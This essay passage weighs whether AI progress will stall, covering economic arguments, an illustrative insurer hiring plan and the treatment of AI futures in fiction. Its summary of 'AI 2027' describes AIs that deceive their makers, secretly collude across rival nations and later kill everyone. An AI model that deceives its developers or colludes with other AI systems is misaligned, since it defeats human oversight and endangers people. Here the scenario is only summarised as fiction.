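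Others doubt that so much depends on progress toward AGI. In *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Landymore reports that the technology analyst Benedict Evans compares AI spending with that of oil and gas companies, which spend about $600 billion a year. Evans thinks AI can justify similar sums by changing advertising, search and software. Landymore replies that modern society depends on oil and gas, and does not yet need chatbots as much. For Evans to be right, customers must pay enough to cover the investment, which a useful product does not guarantee.

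Gary Marcus, writing in Fortune (2026), compares companies that sell language models to airlines, which have high expenses, strong competition and thin margins, and depend on machines that other companies make. Passengers benefit from air travel even when airlines lose money. If Marcus is right, a crash could come while the models are still improving. He adds that if the losses reached pension funds and banks, governments might have to bail out the AI companies.

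A crash could also cause a slowdown by leaving developers less money for the next training run. In "Slow Burn", a market correction in 2028 reduces credit and business investment in Britain and ruins many start-ups, although there is no recession and the market has mostly recovered by 2030. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) reports that the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund have both expressed alarm about a bubble in AI shares. Planners should treat a crash and a plateau as separate events, because either can happen without the other.

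### When adoption sets the pace

The two British scenarios with the lowest capability rating show that the models' capability alone may determine little of AI's economic effect. In "Slow Burn", companies restrict what AI may do, so it adds little to growth and few people lose their jobs. In "Open Frontier", the models are about as capable, but cheap open ones spread widely and displace many more workers.

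In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI methods, the products built with them and the adoption of those products advance at different speeds. A new model can appear in months, but a hospital may need years to test a product, train its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and change its procedures. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if the methods keep improving quickly.

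On this view, a plateau in 2027 would barely affect most workplaces for years, because they would still be catching up with the models of 2026. Rapid growth would also be less urgent for employers than it looks on a chart of time horizons. The low profits and limited use that executives report are consistent with this view, but also with a short delay.

There are two good objections. AI developers can use a new model in their own research immediately, so the feedback loop at a company like Anthropic does not depend on how quickly hospitals or banks adopt the model. New companies can also organize their work around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals, which may force those rivals to adopt AI faster.

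Analysts disagree mainly about what holds adoption back. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that better models will speed adoption, which they will if the main obstacle is unreliability. They will help much less if the main obstacles are law, habit and the difficulty of reorganizing. The office also allows that high capability could coexist with low adoption.

### Carlini's wide error bars

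Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, thinks most people are too sure which scenario will happen. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), he wrote that he would not be surprised if language models outperformed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years. He also would not be surprised if the models of 2030 were cheaper and better only in ordinary ways. He thought an outcome between these extremes was more likely than either.

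Carlini points out to those who expect a plateau that physics explains why a taller tower or a hot-air balloon will never reach the Moon. Nobody has found a comparable law for language models, and models have kept passing the limits people proposed. Carlini himself was once wrongly sure that a system trained to predict the next token could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He now asks skeptics to write down, in advance, a specific task that would change their minds.

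Carlini offers NASA as a caution to those who expect rapid growth. Its share of the American federal budget was 0.1% in 1958, then grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four. The share then halved within five years and never recovered, though someone extrapolating from its growth in the 1960s could reasonably have expected a base on the Moon. Carlini fears that AI developers are also making progress by brute force, which lasts only as long as somebody pays for it.

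Carlini names signs to watch for, which partly answers the objection that a range this wide can hardly be wrong. He would doubt rapid growth if nobody had used one generation of models to train the next within a year or two, and he would expect a plateau to bring more disappointments like GPT-4.5 and a shortage of funding. But the first test was too easy, since he thought DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had already come close to passing it with its reasoning model r1.

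Analysts also have to update the range as evidence arrives. Models are already much stronger than those Carlini had seen in March 2025, so anyone who plans around his lower extreme now is preparing for something worse than a standstill. He disclosed a possible conflict of interest, because he was joining Anthropic the following week. His essay is unusually fair to both sides, but it doesn't give employers a way to decide how many people to hire.

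### A five-year hiring plan

After the launch of GPT-5, the Swedish consultancy Kairos Future published *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better?*, a commentary on Cal Newport's *New Yorker* article. It states that progress "has plateaued" and recommends pilot projects, tools for particular fields and staff who know how to use them. The claim about progress looked wrong within months, when Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out. The advice was still sound, because a company benefits from pilots and trained staff whether or not models improve.

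An analyst can look for such decisions deliberately. Suppose that in December 2026 she advises an insurer with 100 people who settle claims. Ten of them leave each year, and for simplicity none of the new recruits do. All the numbers in this example are invented. She considers three branches:

- In a standstill, models stay as they are, but the insurer learns to use them better and needs 80 people by the end of 2031.
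- In a slowdown, it needs 65.
- With continued growth, it needs 50. The models could do more than that implies, but regulators and customers still want people involved.

Hiring six, three or no people every year would produce these numbers. The analyst assumes that each surplus employee costs $80,000 in severance and wasted training, and that each missing one costs $120,000 in temporary staff. She compares the three plans with a fourth, in which the insurer hires three people a year in 2027 and 2028 and then decides again.

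| Plan | Cost in a standstill | Cost in a slowdown | Cost with growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six a year | $0 | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| Three a year | $1.8 million | $0 | $1.2 million |
| Nobody | $3.6 million | $1.8 million | $0 |
| Three a year, then review | $0.24 million | $0 | $0.48 million |

The table counts only the position at the end of 2031. In a standstill, the insurer would have to hire eight people each year after the review. It would end with four more trainees than under steady hiring, each of whom she counts as half a missing employee. It would also be up to six people short in 2028, which overtime might cover. With growth, it would stop hiring after the review and finish with six people too many.

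Planning only for growth is the most expensive mistake in the table, because an insurer that hires nobody and then faces a standstill is 30 people short and has no trainees to promote. Hiring nobody is a better choice than the review plan only if the analyst thinks the chance of growth is roughly 80% or more. Different costs would change these figures, but the review plan does well because it delays the expensive choice until she knows more.

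Hiring three people a year for two years is therefore the decision that works in all three branches. The insurer should also train them to check AI's work and handle disputed claims. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) bases its scenarios on how fast AI advances and how ready workers are for it, and an insurer can influence only the second. Companies hire fewer juniors even in "Slow Burn", so it makes sense to hire fewer people than leave, but if the insurer stopped hiring altogether, it would have nobody to replace its experienced staff.

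Before the review, the analyst can collect three kinds of evidence:

1. She can give every important new model the same 200 old claims, kept private, and count how many it settles correctly. If new models from several developers show no gain for a year, a standstill becomes more likely. With 200 claims, a difference of less than about eight points between two models could be chance.
2. She can record how many minutes of staff time each real claim takes, including checking. If models do better on the old claims but this figure doesn't fall, the obstacle is inside the company, and it should not cut hiring just because the models have improved.
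3. She can watch whether developers cancel large training runs because they cannot raise the money, which would make a slowdown more likely.

The insurer should prepare separately for a financial crash. A crash could put its AI supplier out of business or raise the supplier's prices while models were still improving, so the insurer should avoid long contracts and test a second supplier. A crash could also damage the insurer's own investments, and the company might then have to stop hiring for reasons unrelated to what AI can do.

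## How the same beliefs shape near-future fiction

A novelist who sets a book in 2032 must decide what the machines in it can do, and that depends on whether she expects AI to keep improving. She has to commit to one future in print, while an insurer that is unsure about AI can hire a few people, wait two years and look again.

### The opaque wall

Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers had felt the approach of the Singularity before most other people. He said that more and more writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set unimaginable developments millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable quite soon. Even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to an age after humans.

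Vinge's wall limits how far ahead a writer can foresee. It moves the opposite way from the wall in the headlines, because faster AI progress brings it closer and a stall pushes it back. Vinge expected the Singularity between 2005 and 2030, so a writer in 1993 could hope to describe the next 12 to 37 years. A writer in December 2026 who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and the Singularity soon afterward, has perhaps a year or two. If she expects progress at half that speed, she has twice as long. If she believes in a permanent plateau, she faces no wall from AI, and 2060 is no harder to imagine than it was for novelists a century ago.

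Speaking to the computing association USENIX, Vinge (2005) said that many writers felt they had to deal with the Singularity, if only to explain why it stayed mostly offstage. He estimated that about half of modern interstellar adventures had posthuman characters in the background. A few writers had begun to set stories in the decades when the Singularity was likely to happen. He called this nearly impossible, because the story has to remain fun while its characters become impossible for humans to understand.

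In the same talk he matched novels to the three things that can happen to exponential growth in computer hardware:

| Hardware | Resulting world | A novel Vinge matched to it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, then collapse | Every computer chip fails, and civilization with it | S. M. Stirling's *Dies the Fire* |
| Growth, then leveling off | Programmers maintain old software forever | Vinge's *A Deepness in the Sky* |
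| Continued growth | The Singularity | Charles Stross's *Accelerando* |

The middle row is the plateau. Vinge suggested a half-joking law for it, in which software's effectiveness grows only as the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty years, but software improves by just ten equal steps. Reasoning models often improve this way as their computation increases. In such a world a novelist can see a long way ahead, because the next step is no bigger than the last. *A Deepness in the Sky* is set thousands of years after both hardware and software have stopped improving, and its programmers work partly as archaeologists.

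### The Age of Failed Dreams

Two years later the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, invited Vinge to speak in San Francisco. He still considered a Singularity the most likely future short of catastrophe, but he believed nobody could think usefully about what came after one. So in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (Vinge, 2007), he described the alternative. He thought a good science-fiction writer, like a good planner, should always consider other outcomes.

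His alternative starts with a failure of software. In his notes for the talk, Vinge lists the symptoms, which form a chain of causes:

1. People go on writing software by hand, and projects meant to exploit better hardware fail in ever more spectacular ways.
2. Some fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. A bug in an automatic air-traffic system, for example, might bring a dozen planes to the same point at the same moment.
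3. Customers stop wanting faster chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow their improvements. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, ends without having reached any physical limit.
4. Research on new materials stagnates, partly for lack of new computers.

People have superb entertainment and enormous databases, but no software that can make proper use of the data. They come to call these years the "Age of Failed Dreams". In 2040, elderly nerds wander retirement homes asking what happened to the Singularity.

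The start of this chain now looks wrong. Developers learned to train programs instead of writing every rule by hand, and language models became more capable when developers used more hardware. But a novelist could start the chain at its third link. If companies decided AI wasn't worth its cost, they would stop paying for it, developers would order fewer chips, and manufacturers would slow down much as Vinge imagined. This is a plausible beginning for a story because some executives report no gain in productivity, even though the models have kept improving.

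Vinge then sketched three long-run futures without a Singularity. In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives nations back to mutually assured destruction, and they use their nuclear weapons in one "bad afternoon". In "The Golden Age", the population settles at about three billion, education spreads, and people stay healthy enough in old age to care about the distant future. In "The Wheel of Time", which he thought the most probable, civilizations repeatedly collapse and recover, and the lasting heroes are the archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who dig up lost tools. He thought self-sufficient settlements in space offered the best protection.

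These futures differ more than their shared premise suggests. Once machines stop improving, what happens next depends on human choices and accidents, which novelists usually write about. In a story about the Singularity, by contrast, no character a reader could follow makes the important decisions.

Vinge's novel *Rainbows End* (2006) is set in 2025 and stops just short of the threshold. Robert Gu, a famous poet cured of Alzheimer's disease, has to go back to school to learn to use the computers that everyone now wears in their clothes and contact lenses. A conspirator who calls himself Rabbit may be an artificial intelligence, but Vinge never says whether he is. In his notes for the talk, Vinge suggested that the book might illustrate the trends behind the Golden Age, depending on what readers made of such "incipiently transhuman players". The ambiguity lets humans keep driving the plot,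 though the reader suspects they won't for much longer.

In the real 2025, Alzheimer's still had no cure, and hardly anyone wears a computer in a contact lens. These errors hurt the book less than they would have hurt a forecast, because it is mainly about an arrogant old man who has to learn from teenagers.

### Superintelligence, a treaty and bad architecture

Recent stories about AI start from more specific premises. Three of them show how much depends on the choice.

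The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* assumes that growth continues. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more entertaining. They say they weren't aiming for any particular conclusion. In the ending they finished first, the United States and China race each other, their AIs secretly make a deal, and the AIs later kill everyone. The team wrote the more hopeful branch afterward to show how things could go well. In it, the leading American company gives up part of its lead to make its AI trustworthy.

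AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, keeps the premise of growth but has governments restrain it. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the intervention. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that American leaders in the story make only good decisions, while everyone else behaves naturally and cheats when cheating helps them. The United States and China track down an estimated 98.5% of the world's AI chips, move them to data centers that both can inspect, and raise a shared ceiling on what AI may do. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at about the level of the greatest human minds.

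In the short story *Slopworld 2035*, AI stays mediocre but spreads anyway. A corporation called Vastum buys an architecture firm and replaces 99% of its architects with a chatbot. Thom, a property developer, uses it to design an apartment block. The chatbot only fills in a form for a conventional program, and underpaid workers in India secretly take over when a customer gets frustrated. The basement is in the wrong place for the pipes, there is no boiler room, and the apartments grow mold. Thom still makes more money than he would have with human architects, because investors are paying Vastum to sell at a loss. Other industries follow. Vastum and its rivals attack the experts who complain, and eventually an AI warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

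| | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040* | *Slopworld 2035* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 | As much as the greatest human minds in the mid-2030s, far more after 2040 | Work that looks good until an expert checks it |
| Work | People manage teams of AIs until the AIs need no managers | Optional for most people, who live on a public dividend | People correct AI's mistakes or sell recordings of their daily lives |
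| Politics | An arms race between two countries | A treaty between them, with inspections | Rule by companies that also control the media |
| Source of danger | AIs that deceive their makers | Hidden chips, and treaties that fall apart | People who trust AI too much |
| Main characters | Governments, companies and AIs | Governments, companies and AIs | A developer, fired experts, executives who believe their own advertising |

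A story that assumes rapid AI progress has a fast plot with few people in it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* still includes human drama in the part about late 2026. Junior programmers can't find jobs, people who know how to supervise AIs are getting rich, and 10,000 protesters march in Washington. A year later in the story, AIs make the decisions that matter, and every few weeks bring a change that would once have taken a decade, so the plot has no time for slower human events such as a lawsuit or a divorce.

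The treaty in *AI 2040* restores some of that time by putting a capability wall where the authors need one, which delays the point beyond which they can't foresee events. For a decade, readers can roughly picture the machines, since everyone has some idea of what a genius can do. The authors can describe details of everyday life, such as a yearly dividend of $25,000 per person in 2033 that rises to $1.6 million in 2035. The missing 1.5% of chips also sets a deadline, because a cheat would need more than ten years to build a dangerous AI in secret. Astral Codex Ten admits that the intelligence explosion follows so soon after 2040 only for the sake of the narrative, and that the AIs might sensibly wait until 2100.

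The story's politics are somewhat strained as a result. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the American government in the story never seizes the AI companies. Both presidential candidates are competing to sound tough on AI, the law offers ways to do it, and the country once banned alcohol. This is a good objection to both the plot and the policy. It is convenient for the writers to have politicians respond to AI as safety researchers would, but readers may not find such politicians believable.

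*Slopworld 2035* has more ordinary characters than the other stories and gives them more to do. Because the AI is bad at its job, people patch its mistakes, hide them, profit from them or live with them. The story shares several disasters with Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, including crashing planes and a final nuclear exchange. But in Vinge's version, people abandon a project once money can no longer disguise its failure, and the failed software ends the computer boom. In *Slopworld 2035*, money and control of the media disguise every failure, so people never give up on the AI, and Vastum's failed software keeps its boom going.

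The two premises also differ in how well they hold up as AI develops. Astral Codex Ten concedes that if AI brings only a few impressive gadgets in the 2040s, Alexander is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters. *Slopworld 2035* claims almost the reverse, that the same dangers would remain even if AI improved enormously, as long as people's trust in it grew even faster. The story's conflict between trust and reliability would therefore stay relevant even as its details dated, and a chatbot that can only fill in a form already looks weak beside the models of 2026.

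### What novelists say about their own choices

The writers quoted below attribute their choices of date and setting to politics, the climate, slow publishers or the pace of change. None of them says that a plateau in AI led to a choice of setting. This gives little support to the idea that novelists now choose dates and settings according to whether they believe in a wall. The writers quoted are only a few who happened to explain themselves in public, so their statements can't show how common any of these reasons is.

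Charles Stross has been complaining the longest. His 2005 novel *Accelerando* follows three generations of a family through a Singularity. He told AFP (2025) that he had been trying to capture the shock of working as an overstretched programmer at a fast-growing internet company. He said he was now "fleeing screaming from writing about the near future" because of climate change and the influence of men like Elon Musk on the American government. His plans for new work do involve AI, though. "What if there is not a singularity but everybody believes in it?" he asked, and imagined distant descendants fighting holy wars over who will set the rules in a digital heaven that nobody has built.

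Charles Stross had trouble with near-future fiction long before language models. Gizmodo's *Charles Stross Says You Can No Longer Write Near-Future Science Fiction* reports his argument that publication takes so long that events can overtake a story before anyone reads it. In Futurismic's *The near future is not amenable to fiction writers*, he is quoted as saying that the 2010 British election produced a coalition he had not foreseen, and that this was the second time real events had wrecked a near-future story while he was writing it. After the political upsets of 2016, Stross pointed out that a far-future setting avoids this problem, because in the year 2400 the events of 2016 are as remote as those of 1816. By the end of 2025 he was working on space opera.

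The clearest statement about AI comes from S. Andrew Swann, an American novelist who started with six science-fiction books and now writes fantasy. Swann (2025) explains that a novel takes so long to write that technology or events will probably overtake it before it is finished. He compares AI with its state a year earlier and finds that he can't invent a future he finds believable. So he moved to settings where he can fix the date. When he reissued an old novel, he added a year in the 1990s instead of updating its references. Swann gave up on inventing a future because AI was changing too fast, which is the opposite of a wall in capability and very close to Vinge's wall of foresight.

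Other writers are vaguer. In April 2025 the Canadian novelist Schroeder (2025) told subscribers that his next book, *Nightless*, needed a credible near future and that "recent events" had sent him back to the beginning, but he did not say in that announcement which events he meant. By September he had followed it with an essay on "the dangers of writing very-near-future science fiction". In *Fiction & AI* (2025), a novelist admits that he put off a blog post on the subject for fear that AI would make it obsolete before he could publish it. He expects novels about AI to return to the methods of early twentieth-century modernism, with many voices, fragments of experience and a close view of the inner life. That approach might also be safer, because descriptions of software become outdated faster than descriptions of a character's confusion.

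The work of two skeptical writers shows how hard it is to trace a story's setting to a belief about AI. In a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, Ted Chiang doubted that a machine could make itself ever more intelligent. He used the example of a compiler, which translates programs into a form computers can run. A better compiler can improve its own code once, but running it again brings no further gain. His novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) fits this view, since its characters spend years raising digital creatures that learn as slowly as children. Ramez Naam doubts that AI research can yet accelerate itself. In his *Nexus* trilogy, people around 2040 link their minds with a drug, which is one of Vinge's other routes to the Singularity. Both men wrote these stories years before ChatGPT, so claims about a wall in language models cannot explain them.

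### "Not in the business of predicting the future"

Many writers would say that it doesn't matter whether they get AI right. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* (2025), Stross says that science-fiction authors are entertainers who sometimes predict correctly by accident. He gives two of his own novels as examples. He wrote *Halting State* in 2005 and 2006 and set it in 2017. People in the novel wear augmented-reality goggles, which did not catch on. *Rule 34*, set in 2022, has an AI that isn't conscious but takes an alarming part in people's relationships. He thinks this came close to predicting the world of language models.

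Doctorow (2007) says in *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights* that science fiction is about the present. When people imagine the future, they use evidence as far as it goes and fill the gaps with the world around them. Doctorow calls the Singularity a "progressive apocalypse", the point at which so much progress has happened that none is left. In Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, novelist Kim Stanley Robinson compares a science-fiction story to the paired photographs in a stereoscope. One picture is a possible future and the other is how the present feels, and the reader sees depth by combining them. Read this way, the Singularity expresses a fear that science and technology have gained a momentum nobody controls.

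This account fits the three AI stories well. *AI 2027* centers on the rivalry with China that preoccupied Washington in 2025. *Slopworld 2035* features the chatbots of 2025, "vibe coding" (letting AI write a program without checking the code) and resentment of experts. Future readers may value both mainly as records of what people feared in 2025.

The defense that fiction needn't predict accurately helps some works more than others. It doesn't apply to *AI 2027*, which states that its goal is predictive accuracy. *AI 2040* is a proposal, so it fails if its steps wouldn't work, even if nobody tries them. *Slopworld 2035* says that its story probably won't come true and warns readers not to treat it as a forecast. Stories lead readers to accept claims they would question in an argument, and a story can't express a probability because it has to state that one thing happened.

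The reply doesn't solve another problem for novelists, which is that a reader can know a book isn't a prediction and still stop believing in it. If its characters in 2032 marvel at something her phone did last year, she will think about the mistake instead of the characters. Swann happily accepts other authors' futures but can't ignore this problem in his own work.

After rereading *Forests of the Night*, one of Swann's early novels, a reader reassured Swann in a comment on the post that its American poverty, discrimination and opportunistic politicians were still relevant. Robinson describes a method he calls looking for dominants, which might help produce fiction that stays relevant in this way. In 1964 Isaac Asimov made about 50 predictions for 2014, and by Robinson's count slightly more than half were right. Asimov did much better on the largest question, because he saw that population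 growth would put pressure on everything else. A novelist writing about AI could similarly look for a conflict that will matter whatever the models can do.

### Planning a novel for 2032

Suppose a novelist finishes a draft in December 2026. Her publisher will release it in December 2028, and the story is set in December 2032. A footbridge designed mostly by an AI has collapsed, and the engineer who approved the design has to find out why.

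She needs to know how long a job the AI of 2032 can do alone. As a starting point she takes 16 hours, METR's lower bound for the best 50% time horizon of March 2026. Converting later horizons into working time, at 2,000 hours a year, gives her three futures:

| Branch | When she finishes the draft | When the book comes out | When the story takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth: the horizon doubles every four months | 16 hours | 6 months | about 2,000 years |
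| Slowdown: the first doubling takes four months, and each later one 30% longer than the last | 16 hours | 6 weeks | about 1 year |
| Standstill | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |

The figures are rough, and engineering isn't software, but they are enough to plan with.

**Growth.** Nobody, novelists included, can picture a task that would take one person 2,000 years, so the arithmetic leads back to the opaque wall. An AI that strong would design the bridge, inspect it and investigate the collapse before the engineer could start work. To keep her in the story, the novelist needs something that stops AI from acting, such as a treaty like the one in *AI 2040* or a law that only humans may investigate deaths. The politics of that restriction would become a large part of the book.

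**Slowdown.** The AI can do year-long projects by itself, but half of them fail, and the failures may be hard to spot. The engineer's job is to decide which projects to trust. She no longer understands every calculation she approves, and she may be protecting herself when she says nobody could have understood them all. This is a good premise for a mystery, because the person investigating a failure may also be to blame for it.

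**Standstill.** The AI does about two days' work at a time, and people check it and fit the pieces together. By 2032, companies have had six years to get used to this. The office has many experienced engineers and hardly any young ones. Its reviewers approve most designs without comment, a practice that was already becoming more common at one software company by April 2026. The collapse might happen because everyone assumed someone else had read a particular page.

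The world would keep changing even if AI stopped getting smarter. If the price of AI of a given ability kept falling fivefold each year for two more years, a job that cost $1,000 in 2026 would cost $40 in 2028. AI in 2032 would be no smarter than in 2026, but a small contractor could afford what only large firms had used before.

The author also has to consider what her readers will know in December 2028. If she writes the standstill version and AI keeps growing, they will already be using models that can do six months of work, and her 2032 will look less advanced than their present. Even in a slowdown, they will have models that can do six weeks of work. AI rarely loses abilities it has gained, so a book that underestimates it can be outdated before it is published. If she writes the growth version and AI stands still, readers may find it far-fetched, but they can't prove her wrong for another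 four years.

The slowdown version is the safest on these numbers, because an AI that can handle a year of work is ahead of what readers will have in December 2028 in all three branches. But if growth continues, real models will pass it around April 2029, so the story may already be dated when the paperback comes out.

An author who planned a novel two years earlier on the assumption that AI progress would stop has already run into this problem. She might have read the reports of November 2024, believed in the wall and given her characters in 2032 the AI of that month. AI Futures Project describes the AIs of 2024 as able to turn bullet points into emails and simple requests into working code. The longest time horizon METR had measured by February 2025 was about an hour. Her engineer in 2032 would therefore use AI to write letters and small programs, and would have to watch it closely. By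 late 2026, when she is correcting the proofs, the best models have a time horizon at least sixteen times as long, so the AI in her novel is already less capable than the AI available to her.

She may still be right that AI will stop improving. But a standstill that begins now would leave the world with the AI of late 2026, and only a ban, a war or the collapse of the industry would return it to the AI of 2024. To use the older technology, she would have to write one of those events into the story or set it in the past, as Swann did. An author who starts a standstill novel today is also betting that progress stops now. If models improve for one more year first, her characters should have the AI of late 2027.

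The writer can reduce the risk by making sure the plot doesn't depend on what the machine can do. The question of who is responsible for the bridge arises in every branch, as long as the law still requires a person's signature. The engineer's fear that she signed something she didn't understand would make sense to a reader in any of them. The writer could mention how long a task the engineer's AI can manage in only a few lines of dialogue, which she can still change when the proofs arrive in 2028.
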